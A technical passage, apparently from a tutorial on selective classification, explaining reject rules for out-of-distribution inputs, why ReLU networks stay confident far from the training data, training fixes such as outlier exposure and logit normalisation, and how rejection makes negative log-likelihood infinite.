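In SIRC, $a$ is three standard deviations below the average of $S_2$ on ID data, and $b$ is one over the standard deviation. For an input with an average $S_2$, the second factor is 1.05, so the decision depends almost entirely on confidence. The factor is 2 at three standard deviations below the average and 21 at six. A useless second score does little harm, because it rarely falls far below its average. In the experiments, a version of SIRC that used entropy in place of confidence raised the average AUROC for out-of-distribution inputs from 0.918 to 0.934, with almost no loss on misclassified inputs.

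Because SIRC multiplies its two terms, it can fail to reject an unfamiliar input when the network is confident. Suppose the network labels a screwdriver "cow" with confidence 0.999, and its $S_2$ is six standard deviations below average. The SIRC score is 0.001 × 21, or 0.02. An ordinary cow with confidence 0.9 gets 0.1 × 1.05, or 0.11, so SIRC would reject the cow first. The optimal formula adds its two terms, so a large likelihood ratio is enough to reject an input even if the network is certain.

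Franc and colleagues compared the two formulas on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The percentages below give equal weight to errors on accepted ID inputs and to accepted OOD inputs, averaged over all levels of ID acceptance. Lower is better.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| SIRC with gradient norm | 16.99 | 12.96 | 7.70 | 10.24 | 9.80 |
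| Weighted sum with ASH | 18.74 | 13.47 | 6.82 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
| POSCOD's likelihood ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 | 9.75 |
| Weighted sum with POSCOD's ratio | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |

The gradient norm and ASH detect outsiders without training on any. With such scores, neither formula is best on every set, and neither improves much on plain confidence for SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble the known ones. Putting an estimate of the actual likelihood ratio into the optimal formula gives the large gain. The ratio alone does worse than confidence on four of the five sets, so detecting outsiders is not enough either.

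POSCOD has an advantage here that a real system may lack. Half of its unlabelled mixture came from the same outside collection that supplied the test images, though the images themselves were different.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show what happens when the outsiders change. They arrived at the same kind of rule from a different starting point, a limit on the total share of inputs that the system may reject. If $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an outsider, the optimal rule rejects when

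$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})(1-\hat p)+c_{\text{out}}\,g(x)>c_{\text{in}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the true probability of the most likely known class. With $c_{\text{out}}=0$ this is Chow's rule, and with $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ it is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. In between, it acts like a confidence threshold that depends on the input. If $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, the system needs a confidence of 0.6 when no outsider looks like the input and 0.9 when $g=0.5$. Above a ratio of two thirds it rejects whatever the confidence.

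They built two versions, which they call plug-in estimators because each puts estimates into this formula. One combines existing scores and needs only ID data. The other also trains on an unlabelled mixture. They tested both on CIFAR-100, with half the test inputs out-of-distribution. When the mixture contained the same kind of out-of-distribution inputs as the test, the trained version was best on most sets. When those inputs were photographs of places, its combined risk was 0.199, against 0.338 for confidence and 0.333 for the better of two SIRC variants.

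Results were mixed when the out-of-distribution (OOD) data in training and testing came from different sources. For photographs of house numbers, a version trained on an assortment of web images had a risk of 0.315, compared with 0.307 for confidence alone and 0.205 for the best version that used only ID data. As with the two valleys, a wrong assumption about OOD data can lead to higher risk than no assumption.

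Narasimhan and colleagues also got mixed results on ImageNet with no OOD examples in training. Their plug-in rule beat every competitor on five of eight OOD sets when it used a score called the residual, which measures the part of the representation outside the directions common in ID data. On the other three sets it did worse than plain confidence. A second version, which used the sum of the absolute values in the representation as its score, did worse than plain confidence on all eight. The formula is optimal only when its score is close to the likelihood ratio. Adding a poor score to the conditional risk can worsen a good ranking.

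### A recent test of adding distance

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests how much a distance score adds to error prediction when there are no out-of-distribution images. It compares several ways of predicting which answers are wrong, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 92.9% accuracy. One score is the distance from an image's representation to the average representation of its predicted class. The paper also fits a logistic regression on confidence and entropy, and another on confidence, entropy and distance.

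| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Coverage with 250 calibration images | Coverage with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 | none | 62.0% |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.924 | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 | none | 80.6% |

The last two columns give the share of test images that the system could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%. For this guarantee, Gogulapati counted the errors among accepted calibration images and computed an upper bound on the true error rate that holds for all 315 candidate rules at once with 95% confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule accepted 846, of which 15 were misclassified, giving a bound of 4.0%. With 250 calibration images, no rule that used distance could meet the 5% limit,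 so those systems had to reject every image.

In theory, distance should help little here. Without outsiders, the likelihood ratio is zero for every image, and the conditional risk alone is the best score. Distance could help only by improving the estimate of that risk. That adding it did so much harm is more surprising, since the regression could have given it a weight of zero. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that most correct answers have nearly identical confidences, so even a modest distance term changes their ranking.

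His result measures how much a distance term worsens performance on ordinary inputs, a loss that might be acceptable in a system that receives many inputs unlike its training data. It comes from one training run on one dataset. The distance was also a simple one that ignores correlations between features, so a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance might worsen performance less.

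## Why accepted outsiders get confident labels

Suppose the camera records a tractor, and the cow-and-camel network gives it logits of 5.5 and 0.5. At the network's temperature of 2, these become probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. If the tractor's epistemic score is 6.4, it falls below the threshold of 7.2, so the reject-or-classify rule accepts the tractor and outputs (0.92, 0.08, 0). The high probability of "cow" has two sources, because it is a product:

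$$P(\text{cow}\mid x)=P(\text{known class}\mid x)\times P(\text{cow}\mid x,\ \text{known class}).$$

The rule alone sets the probability that an input belongs to a known class, giving 1 to every input it accepts and 0 to every input it rejects. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe this as accepting and rejecting with total confidence. If half of all photographs with a score near 6.4 showed outsiders, the right value would be 0.5, and "cow" would get a probability of 0.46. The rejected blue cow gets a value of 0, even though the network recognised it easily.

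The network alone divides the probability between cow and camel. It computes the 0.92 before the rule compares any score with the threshold, so the rule doesn't cause this confidence. The rule also doesn't correct it, because it returns the network's probabilities unchanged for every accepted input.

The rule's certainty is the same for every input, but the network's confidence in a known class depends on the outsider and on the network's design and training.

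### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) after each layer, replacing negative numbers with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

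As long as the same units stay above zero, every layer only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so the whole network is linear apart from a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within region $r$ its logits are

$$f(x)=V_r\,x+a_r.$$

Convolutions, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling keep this form. The theorem's condition on the weights is that no matrix $V_r$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

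$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}p_k(\alpha x)=1.$$

The proof has four steps.

1. Multiplying $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ traces a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray ends up in one of them for good.
2. In that last region, the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha\langle v_j,x\rangle+a_j$, where $v_j$ is row $j$ of the matrix. As $\alpha$ grows, the logit follows a straight line with slope $\langle v_j,x\rangle$.
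3. Since the rows differ, two classes have the same slope only in exceptional directions, which have probability zero if the direction is random. In every other direction a single class $k$ has the highest slope.
4. The probability of that class is

$$p_k(\alpha x)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne k}e^{\alpha\langle v_j-v_k,\,x\rangle+a_j-a_k}}.$$

Every exponent falls without limit as $\alpha$ grows, so the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1.

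If two classes had identical rows and shared the highest slope, the difference between their logits would stay constant, and the confidence would settle below 1. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine this happening in a normally trained network unless its output is constant, and they know of no way to cause it through training.

The simplest example has one numerical input $x$ and the logits $(x,-x)$. The difference between the logits is $2x$, so the confidence for positive $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ changes this to $1/(1+e^{-2x/T})$.

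| $x$ | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | At $T=2$ | At $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 3, −3 | 0.9975 | 0.953 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 5, −5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 50, −50 | above 0.99999 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

With temperature scaling, confidence still rises with distance, but more slowly. At a temperature of 10, the network reaches each level of confidence at ten times the distance. A higher temperature also lowers confidence near the training data, where it may have been well calibrated. If the training inputs lie around $x=1$ and the network classifies 88% of them correctly, a temperature of 10 makes it badly underconfident there, yet its confidence still reaches 0.99995 at $x=50$.

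A radial basis function network behaves differently. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples $x_i$,

$$f_k(x)=\sum_i w_{ki}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}.$$

Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are too, and each of the $c$ classes gets a probability near $1/c$. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away a point must be for this to happen. With two classes, $\gamma=1$ and weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities are within 0.01 of one half at any point more than 2.5 units from the nearest training example. So only some classifiers are highly confident far from the training data.

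Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, also changes a network's output far from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. They proved that a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets make the output grow without limit. In small experiments with finite networks, those without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those with it soon levelled off.

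This matters for image classifiers because vision transformers contain layer normalisation, so the straight-line argument doesn't apply to them. But a bounded output can still be confident. If each logit stays between −5 and 5, two logits can differ by 10, which is enough for a confidence of 0.99995. The bound also depends on the training. Ziomek and colleagues show that other weights can fit the training data equally well and give unbounded outputs despite the normalisation.

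### Why photographs get confident labels too

The theorem describes a limit that no image can reach, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to the screwdriver or the tractor. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 8.1, which puts about seven-eighths of the pixel values above 1. They then projected the scaled images back into the permitted range, and the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of them.

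Another test started from noise images and changed each pixel value by at most 0.3 to raise the confidence as much as possible. The average confidence reached 1.000. So many valid images that show nothing get extreme confidence, but a search for the worst image is weak evidence of the confidence an ordinary photograph of a tractor would get.

The training loss provides an explanation that also applies to ordinary photographs. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) treat the list of logits as a vector with a direction, which determines the predicted class, and a length. Once the network classifies a training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further just by increasing the length. The sharp cow has logits of 4 and 1. Doubling them to 8 and 2 raises the probability of "cow" from 0.953 to 0.998 and lowers the loss from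 0.049 to 0.002. Doubling the weights and constants of the final layer is the simplest way to do this, but it also doubles the logits of every other input. The screwdriver's logits go from 2.5 and 0.5 to 5 and 1, and its confidence, before temperature scaling, rises from 0.88 to 0.98.

Wei and colleagues observed this growth during training on CIFAR-10. By the end, the logits had an average length of 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs not used in training. Temperature scaling divides both lengths by the same number, so the SVHN logits remain 85% as long as the CIFAR-10 logits at any temperature.

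Recent measurements show that a network's confidence about outsiders depends heavily on the task. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 0.84 on outsiders from a house-number dataset and 0.86 on those from both CIFAR-100 and a texture dataset. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 0.80 on ImageNet images and between 0.36 and 0.48 on five sets of outsiders.

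An average confidence of 0.4 is moderate, but with a thousand classes it is 400 times what an even split would give. Individual outsiders also vary around these averages, and a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images accepted between 53% and 72% of the outsiders in these five sets. For a network with many classes, treating an outsider as a member of a known class can therefore be a larger error than the network's choice among the classes.

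Results for newer kinds of model are mixed and mostly concern covariate shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that as image quality gets worse, the calibration error of current vision models can fall even though their accuracy also falls, whereas in older models calibration error rises. This can happen, for example, when a model starts out underconfident, because its accuracy then falls toward its stated confidence. The paper identifies ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, as the most reliable under shift. *OODBench* (2026) reports that CLIP and BLIP2, two models that match images with text, often rejected the correct category with high confidence on unusual images.

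Broad training doesn't remove the difficulty with unknown classes either. Detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised ones on a task with photographs of almonds in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images.

### Which outsiders get past the threshold

The outsiders that the rule accepts can have higher confidence than the average over all outsiders. Suppose the engineer uses the negative of the maximum logit as the epistemic score and sets $\theta=-3$, so the rule accepts an input if its largest logit is above 3. The network's temperature is still 2.

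| Outsider | Logits | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.55 | reject |
| Wrench | 0.8, 1.4 | 0.57 | reject |
| Screwdriver | 2.5, 0.5 | 0.73 | reject |
| Dog | 4.6, 1.0 | 0.86 | accept |
| Tractor | 5.5, 0.5 | 0.92 | accept |

The average confidence is 0.73 over all five outsiders and 0.89 over the two that the rule accepts, because the threshold removes the outsiders about which the network was least confident. This happens because the score and the confidence both come from the logits. The effect is strongest when the score is the confidence itself, since every accepted outsider then has a high confidence by definition. When the score is the maximum logit, an input can pass the threshold with low confidence. For example, an input with logits of 4.5 and 4.4 passes with a confidence of only 0.51.

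The rule may have rejected most outsiders, so the effect doesn't mean that it works badly. But someone who reads only the accepted outputs will see few low confidences that might have warned them.

Far from the training data, a score of this kind can fail completely. In the example with logits $(x,-x)$, the largest logit at $x=50$ is 50, so any threshold that accepts $x=1$ also accepts $x=50$. This is why Hein and colleagues say that a reject option can't detect such inputs. Their remark holds for rejectors that rely on the classifier's output, but a rejector that measures the distance to stored training inputs would score $x=50$ as very unusual.

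Rejecting inputs by the distance between representations still produces a selection effect, though a weaker one, because two inputs with nearly the same representation have nearly the same logits. If a dog passes a nearest-neighbour threshold because its representation lies among those of the cows, the network will probably also give it class probabilities like those of a cow.

Li and colleagues report an extreme case of overlap with text data. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them. Confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of the ordinary pairs also accepted more than 92% of the QNLI pairs, so confidence barely distinguished the two tasks.

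### Ensembles of the same networks

An ensemble does not necessarily avoid the problem, even though its members can disagree about an outsider when each is confident. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that four common scores settle at fixed values as an input moves far from the data through an increase in one feature, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. These scores are confidence, the variance of the members' predictions, the entropy of their average and the mutual information. The proof assumes that every logit responds to every feature in the region each member finally reaches.

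Each member is a ReLU network, so its prediction eventually stops changing. Once all the members' predictions have stopped changing, any score computed from them must stay constant too.

Suppose one ensemble member has the logits $(x,-x)$ and another $(2x,-2x)$. At $x=1$ their confidences are 0.88 and 0.98, and the mutual information is 0.022. At $x=5$ both are almost certain of the same class, and the mutual information is only 0.00002. The epistemic score is lower for the farther input, so the rule accepts it. If the second member had the logits $(-x,x)$, the two would predict opposite classes, and the mutual information would rise from 0.33 at $x=1$ towards its maximum of 0.69. Any threshold below 0.69 would then correctly reject the input once $x$ was large enough.

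The theorem shows that the scores stop changing with distance. Whether they settle at a high or a low value depends on whether the ensemble members predict the same class. Ulmer and Cinà do not establish how this value depends on the ensemble's diversity. In their experiment on two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. An ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members had fewer. The scores also kept changing along the boundaries between classes, where the theorem's assumption can fail.

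Ulmer and Cinà's result is most relevant to tables of numbers, where a value in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, it does not directly cover images. Ulmer and Cinà also leave open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that behaves the same way for very large inputs.

### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues concluded that adjusting the output of a ReLU network can't solve the problem, so they changed its training. Their first method, CEDA, fills half of every training batch with noise images and penalises the network for being confident about them. They made these images by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. Their second method, ACET, changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises that confidence.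 The table gives the average confidences they reported for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where an even split over the ten classes would give 0.100.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Worst-case noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

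Neither method harmed accuracy on CIFAR-10. ACET also worked against worst-case noise, where CEDA failed, even though the worst-case search ran for 200 steps in testing and only 40 in training. But neither method changed the confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in the training set, because learning that noise belongs to no class doesn't teach a network to recognise that an animal is unfamiliar.

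ACET leaves the network piecewise linear, so the theorem still applies. For the CIFAR-10 network, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on noise rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it stayed at 9.9.

Tang and colleagues did not see the large improvement on house numbers in their experiments. With their ResNet-18, CEDA lowered the average confidence on house numbers only from 0.84 to 0.72, and ACET lowered it only to 0.82. On ImageNet the two methods made almost no difference. The table gives average confidences for a ResNet-50 and includes OTIS, a method that Tang and colleagues propose. OTIS uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to create images that lie between dissimilar training examples, and penalises confidence on those images.

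| Training | Test error | ImageNet | OpenImage-O | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 0.797 | 0.438 | 0.358 | 0.465 |
| CEDA | 24.7% | 0.799 | 0.444 | 0.348 | 0.472 |
| ACET | 25.2% | 0.789 | 0.430 | 0.353 | 0.465 |
| OTIS | 26.4% | 0.889 | 0.350 | 0.310 | 0.388 |

OTIS lowers the average confidence on outsiders, but it also lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The lower average barely helps a confidence threshold reject outsiders. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the share of textures accepted rose from 66.1% to 66.5%, and the share of OpenImage-O photographs accepted fell from 66.8% to 64.0%. These shares depend on how much the outsiders overlap in confidence with the lowest-confidence ordinary images, and the averages can move apart without reducing this overlap much.

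### Training on real outsiders

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had less success with noise. Their classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the distorted images and detected new outsiders no better than before. They used real images instead. In outlier exposure, the network minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac1c\sum_{j=1}^{c}\log p_j(x')\Bigr].$$

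The first term is the usual loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every known class the same probability on an outlier $x'$. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from a collection of 80 million small web images, excluding any that appear in CIFAR. Ten further rounds of training with $\lambda=0.5$ raised the average AUROC of the confidence score from 0.893 to 0.978 on kinds of outsiders not among the outliers. For CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.731 to 0.879.

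Outlier exposure again helps less with outsiders that resemble the known classes. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 0.84 to 0.56 on house numbers, but only from 0.86 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues found another drawback when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 other classes. The network detected most kinds of unknown class better, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of the known classes, and it also fell on ordinary images. Training a network to give uncertain predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar images may also make its predictions uncertain for known classes in unusual conditions, such as a cow in fog.

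### Limiting the length of the logits

Logit normalisation, the method of Wei and colleagues, needs no outsiders. It removes the reward for longer logits by dividing them by their own length during training:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\frac{e^{f_y/(\tau\|f\|)}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j/(\tau\|f\|)}},$$

where the constant $\tau$ is 0.04 for CIFAR-10. The network can now lower the loss only by changing the direction of its logits. In testing it uses the logits without this division. Their average length was 1.48 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 for house numbers, so an outsider's logits were typically a third as long as an ordinary input's, compared with 85% after normal training. In one pair of examples, ordinary training gave both an ordinary image and an outsider a confidence of 1.0, and logit normalisation gave them 0.66 and 0.14.

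When the confidence threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the average share of outsiders accepted across six sets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. For CIFAR-100 it fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but for photographs of places it fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. A simple penalty on long logits shortened the logits of outsiders and ordinary images about equally, and made detection worse than after normal training.

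The new network is badly underconfident on ordinary images, with an ECE of 67% on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, the second step in building the rule, lowers the ECE to 0.4%, slightly better than the 0.7% after normal training. This takes a temperature below 1, which raises the confidence on outsiders again. A rough calculation from the average logit lengths suggests that much of the benefit remains. At a temperature of 0.3, ten logits with the average length for CIFAR-10 images can give a confidence of at most 0.95, compared with at most 0.38 at the average length for house numbers.

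### Networks that respond to distance

If nothing is known about an input except that it has one of $c$ labels, giving every label the same probability is the most cautious answer. The logarithmic penalty is then $\log c$ whatever the label turns out to be. Any other answer gives some label less than $1/c$, and the penalty is higher if that label is the right one. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, prove this for a family of scoring rules that includes the logarithmic and Brier scores. The best prediction in the worst case is therefore a mixture,

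$$p_j(x)=P(\text{ID}\mid x)\,p_j^{\text{in}}(x)+P(\text{OOD}\mid x)\,\frac1c,$$

where $p_j^{\text{in}}$ is the class probability learned from ordinary data.

SNGP approximates this behaviour with two changes to an ordinary network. Spectral normalisation limits the weights of each layer to preserve the distances between inputs, and a Gaussian process in the final layer gives each logit a variance that grows with distance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* explains that the network by default uses this variance to rescale the logits in a single calculation, without drawing random samples. The result resembles a temperature that rises with distance, unlike the single temperature that failed in the example with logits $(x,-x)$.

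Liu and colleagues show on the two crescents that SNGP needs both of its changes. If the final layer is ordinary, confidence stays high far from the data. An ordinary representation can place outsiders close to the training examples before the Gaussian process measures any distance. They also point out that an ensemble inherits its members' high confidence far from the data, so they see SNGP as a better building block for ensembles.

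Evidence on larger tasks is less consistent. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* rates SNGP as one of the strongest single-network methods, equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. However, SNGP did poorly in the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues. The survey also notes that SNGP does not capture the disagreement between networks that fit the same data in very different ways.

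### Lower confidence and the extra class

These training methods change how the network divides probability among the known classes. They can also let fewer outsiders pass the threshold if the epistemic score depends on the logits or the representation. They don't change what the rule outputs for an outsider that does pass.

Suppose a network like SNGP treats the tractor as equally likely to be ID or OOD. The mixture formula lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.92 to 0.71 and raises that of "camel" from 0.08 to 0.29, because under the formula even an outsider has one of the known labels. If the rule accepts the tractor, the output for "cow", "camel" and "none" is (0.71, 0.29, 0). If the formula included the extra class, the output would be (0.46, 0.04, 0.50). Without it, the tractor's true label, "none", gets a probability of zero and therefore an infinite logarithmic penalty, even if the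 probability is split evenly between the two animals.

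## The effect on negative log-likelihood

The reject-or-classify rule gives "cow" a probability of zero whenever it rejects a cow, so a rejected ID input incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty, as the accepted tractor does. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz state the effect on the rule's NLL in a lemma, which follows from four cases.

### Four cases

An input is either ID or OOD, and the rule either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible penalties.

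| | Accepted: output $(p_1,\dots,p_c,0)$ | Rejected: output $(0,\dots,0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| ID, label $y$ | $-\log p_y(x)$ | $-\log 0=\infty$ |
| OOD, label "none" | $-\log 0=\infty$ | $-\log 1=0$ |

A correct rejection has a negative log-likelihood of zero. An accepted ID input has the same negative log-likelihood as it would under the classifier alone, which is 0.20 for the sharp cow with its probability of 0.82. A false rejection or a false acceptance has an infinite negative log-likelihood, even if the epistemic score was only just on the wrong side of the threshold.

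If a share $\omega$ of the test inputs is OOD, the expected NLL is

$$(1-\omega)\Bigl(P_{\text{in}}(u<\theta)\,\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\mid u<\theta\bigr]+P_{\text{in}}(u\ge\theta)\cdot\infty\Bigr)+\omega\,P_{\text{out}}(u<\theta)\cdot\infty,$$

where zero times infinity counts as zero. The total can be finite only if the rule has no chance of making either mistake.

The infinite values arise only if the zero for "none" is added after the softmax. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz define the output this way, applying the softmax to the known classes and then appending a zero, and their code does the same. In the proof of the lemma, however, they write the zero inside the softmax, as if it were another logit. A logit of zero doesn't give a probability of zero, because $e^0=1$. The tractor's logits after temperature scaling are 2.75 and 0.25, so a third logit of 0 would give "none" a probability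 of 1/(15.64 + 1.28 + 1), or 0.056, and a penalty of 2.9. The lemma therefore holds for the output as they define it, which is evidently what they meant in the proof.

### Why false rejections are enough

With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the rule rejects about 5% of ID inputs by design. The chance that a test on $n$ ID photographs contains no false rejection is $0.95^n$, which is 60% for 10 photographs and 0.6% for 100. Each false rejection incurs an infinite penalty, so the expected NLL is infinite even if the test contains no OOD inputs. Moving the threshold to the 99.9th percentile would make false rejections rarer, but the expected NLL would still be infinite.

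Later correct predictions can't bring an infinite average back down. Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, make this point about river forecasts that name a single outcome as if it were certain. The NLL also becomes useless for comparing reject-or-classify rules, since a rule that catches 99% of screwdrivers gets the same infinite score as one that catches 60%.

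### A test with 1,000 inputs

Suppose an engineer tests the rule on 1,000 photographs, of which 200 are OOD.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| OOD | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The rule rejects 5% of the ID photographs, as intended, and 60% of the OOD ones. It wrongly rejects 40 ID photographs and wrongly accepts 80 OOD ones, so 120 photographs have an infinite penalty.

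The loss for a cow has two parts, because the logarithm turns the product of the rule's probability and the network's into a sum:

$$-\log P(\text{cow}\mid x)=-\log P(\text{known}\mid x)-\log P(\text{cow}\mid x,\ \text{known}).$$

The second term is the network's ordinary loss. The first term and $-\log P(\text{none}\mid x)$ for OOD inputs make up the accept-or-reject part, which contains all the infinite penalties.

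### Probability floors

Programmers usually avoid infinite values by replacing any probability below some small floor with the floor itself. *RCProb* (2026) uses a floor of $10^{-15}$, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses $10^{-6}$, and *AlphaBet* considers 0.001. The table shows how much the 120 mistakes then add to the average loss, in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms.

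| Floor | Penalty for one mistake | Added to the NLL by 120 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.83 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13.8 | 1.66 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 3.32 |
| $10^{-15}$ | 34.5 | 4.14 |

The rule, the photographs and the mistakes are the same in every row, so the NLL mostly measures the programmer's choice of floor. This choice can also change which of two systems looks better. Suppose a second system makes ten fewer of these mistakes, but its ordinary loss is 0.1 nats higher on each of the 760 accepted ID photographs, or 76 nats in total. With a floor of 0.001, avoiding the ten mistakes lowers its total loss by 69 nats, so it looks worse. With a floor of $10^{-6}$, avoiding them lowers the loss by 138 nats, so it looks better.

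A floor can be applied to the score or to the forecasts, and the two create different incentives. *AlphaBet* puts it in the score, which then rewards forecasters for rounding very small probabilities down to zero. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) considers a smoother version, $-\log(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,p_y)$, and notes that the modified loss is no longer proper. Restricting forecasts to the range from $\eta$ to $1-\eta$ leaves the score unchanged and limits the penalty to at most $-\log\eta$. According to a lemma in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), the best permitted forecast is then the true probability if it lies in the range, and the nearest end of the range if it doesn't.

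Errors in the test labels are one good reason for a floor. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that the true probability is then no longer the best forecast, and that a few wrong labels can dominate the logarithmic score. If one label in a thousand is wrong, an event that never happens still appears in the records with a frequency of 0.001, so 0.001 is a sensible lowest forecast. But label errors can't explain a rule that is wrong on 12% of its inputs.

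If the engineer had to use one floor for both accepted and rejected inputs, the best value for this test would be 0.12, the share of inputs on which the rule errs. The accept-or-reject part of the loss would then be 0.37 nats. Setting the floor to 0.001 means assuming that the rule errs on one input in a thousand. The loss is high because the actual error rate is 120 times that.

### Replacing certainty with observed rates

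The engineer can do slightly better by using a separate rate for each decision. Of the 160 rejected photographs, 120 were OOD, so she gives "none" a probability of 0.75 whenever the rule rejects. Of the 840 accepted, 80 were OOD, so she gives "none" a probability of 80/840, or 0.095, whenever the rule accepts. She divides the rest among the known classes in the network's proportions. The output for the screwdriver changes from (0, 0, 1) to (0.18, 0.07, 0.75), and the penalty for the tractor falls from infinity to 2.35.

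The accept-or-reject part of the loss is now

$$\frac{-120\log 0.75-40\log 0.25-80\log\frac{80}{840}-760\log\frac{760}{840}}{1000}=0.354\text{ nats}.$$

The network's ordinary loss on all 800 ID photographs, including the 40 that the rule rejects, is added to this. The decisions stay the same because the threshold still determines which photographs go to the warden. She should not use the largest entry in the output to decide instead. With two classes this would make no difference, but with a thousand classes an accepted input could have a confidence below 0.105, and "none" would then be its largest entry.

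For comparison, a system with no epistemic score could give "none" a probability of 0.2 for every photograph. The table also includes the Brier score, which needs no floor.

| Probability of "none" | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every input | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0 if accepted, 1 if rejected | infinite | 0.120 |
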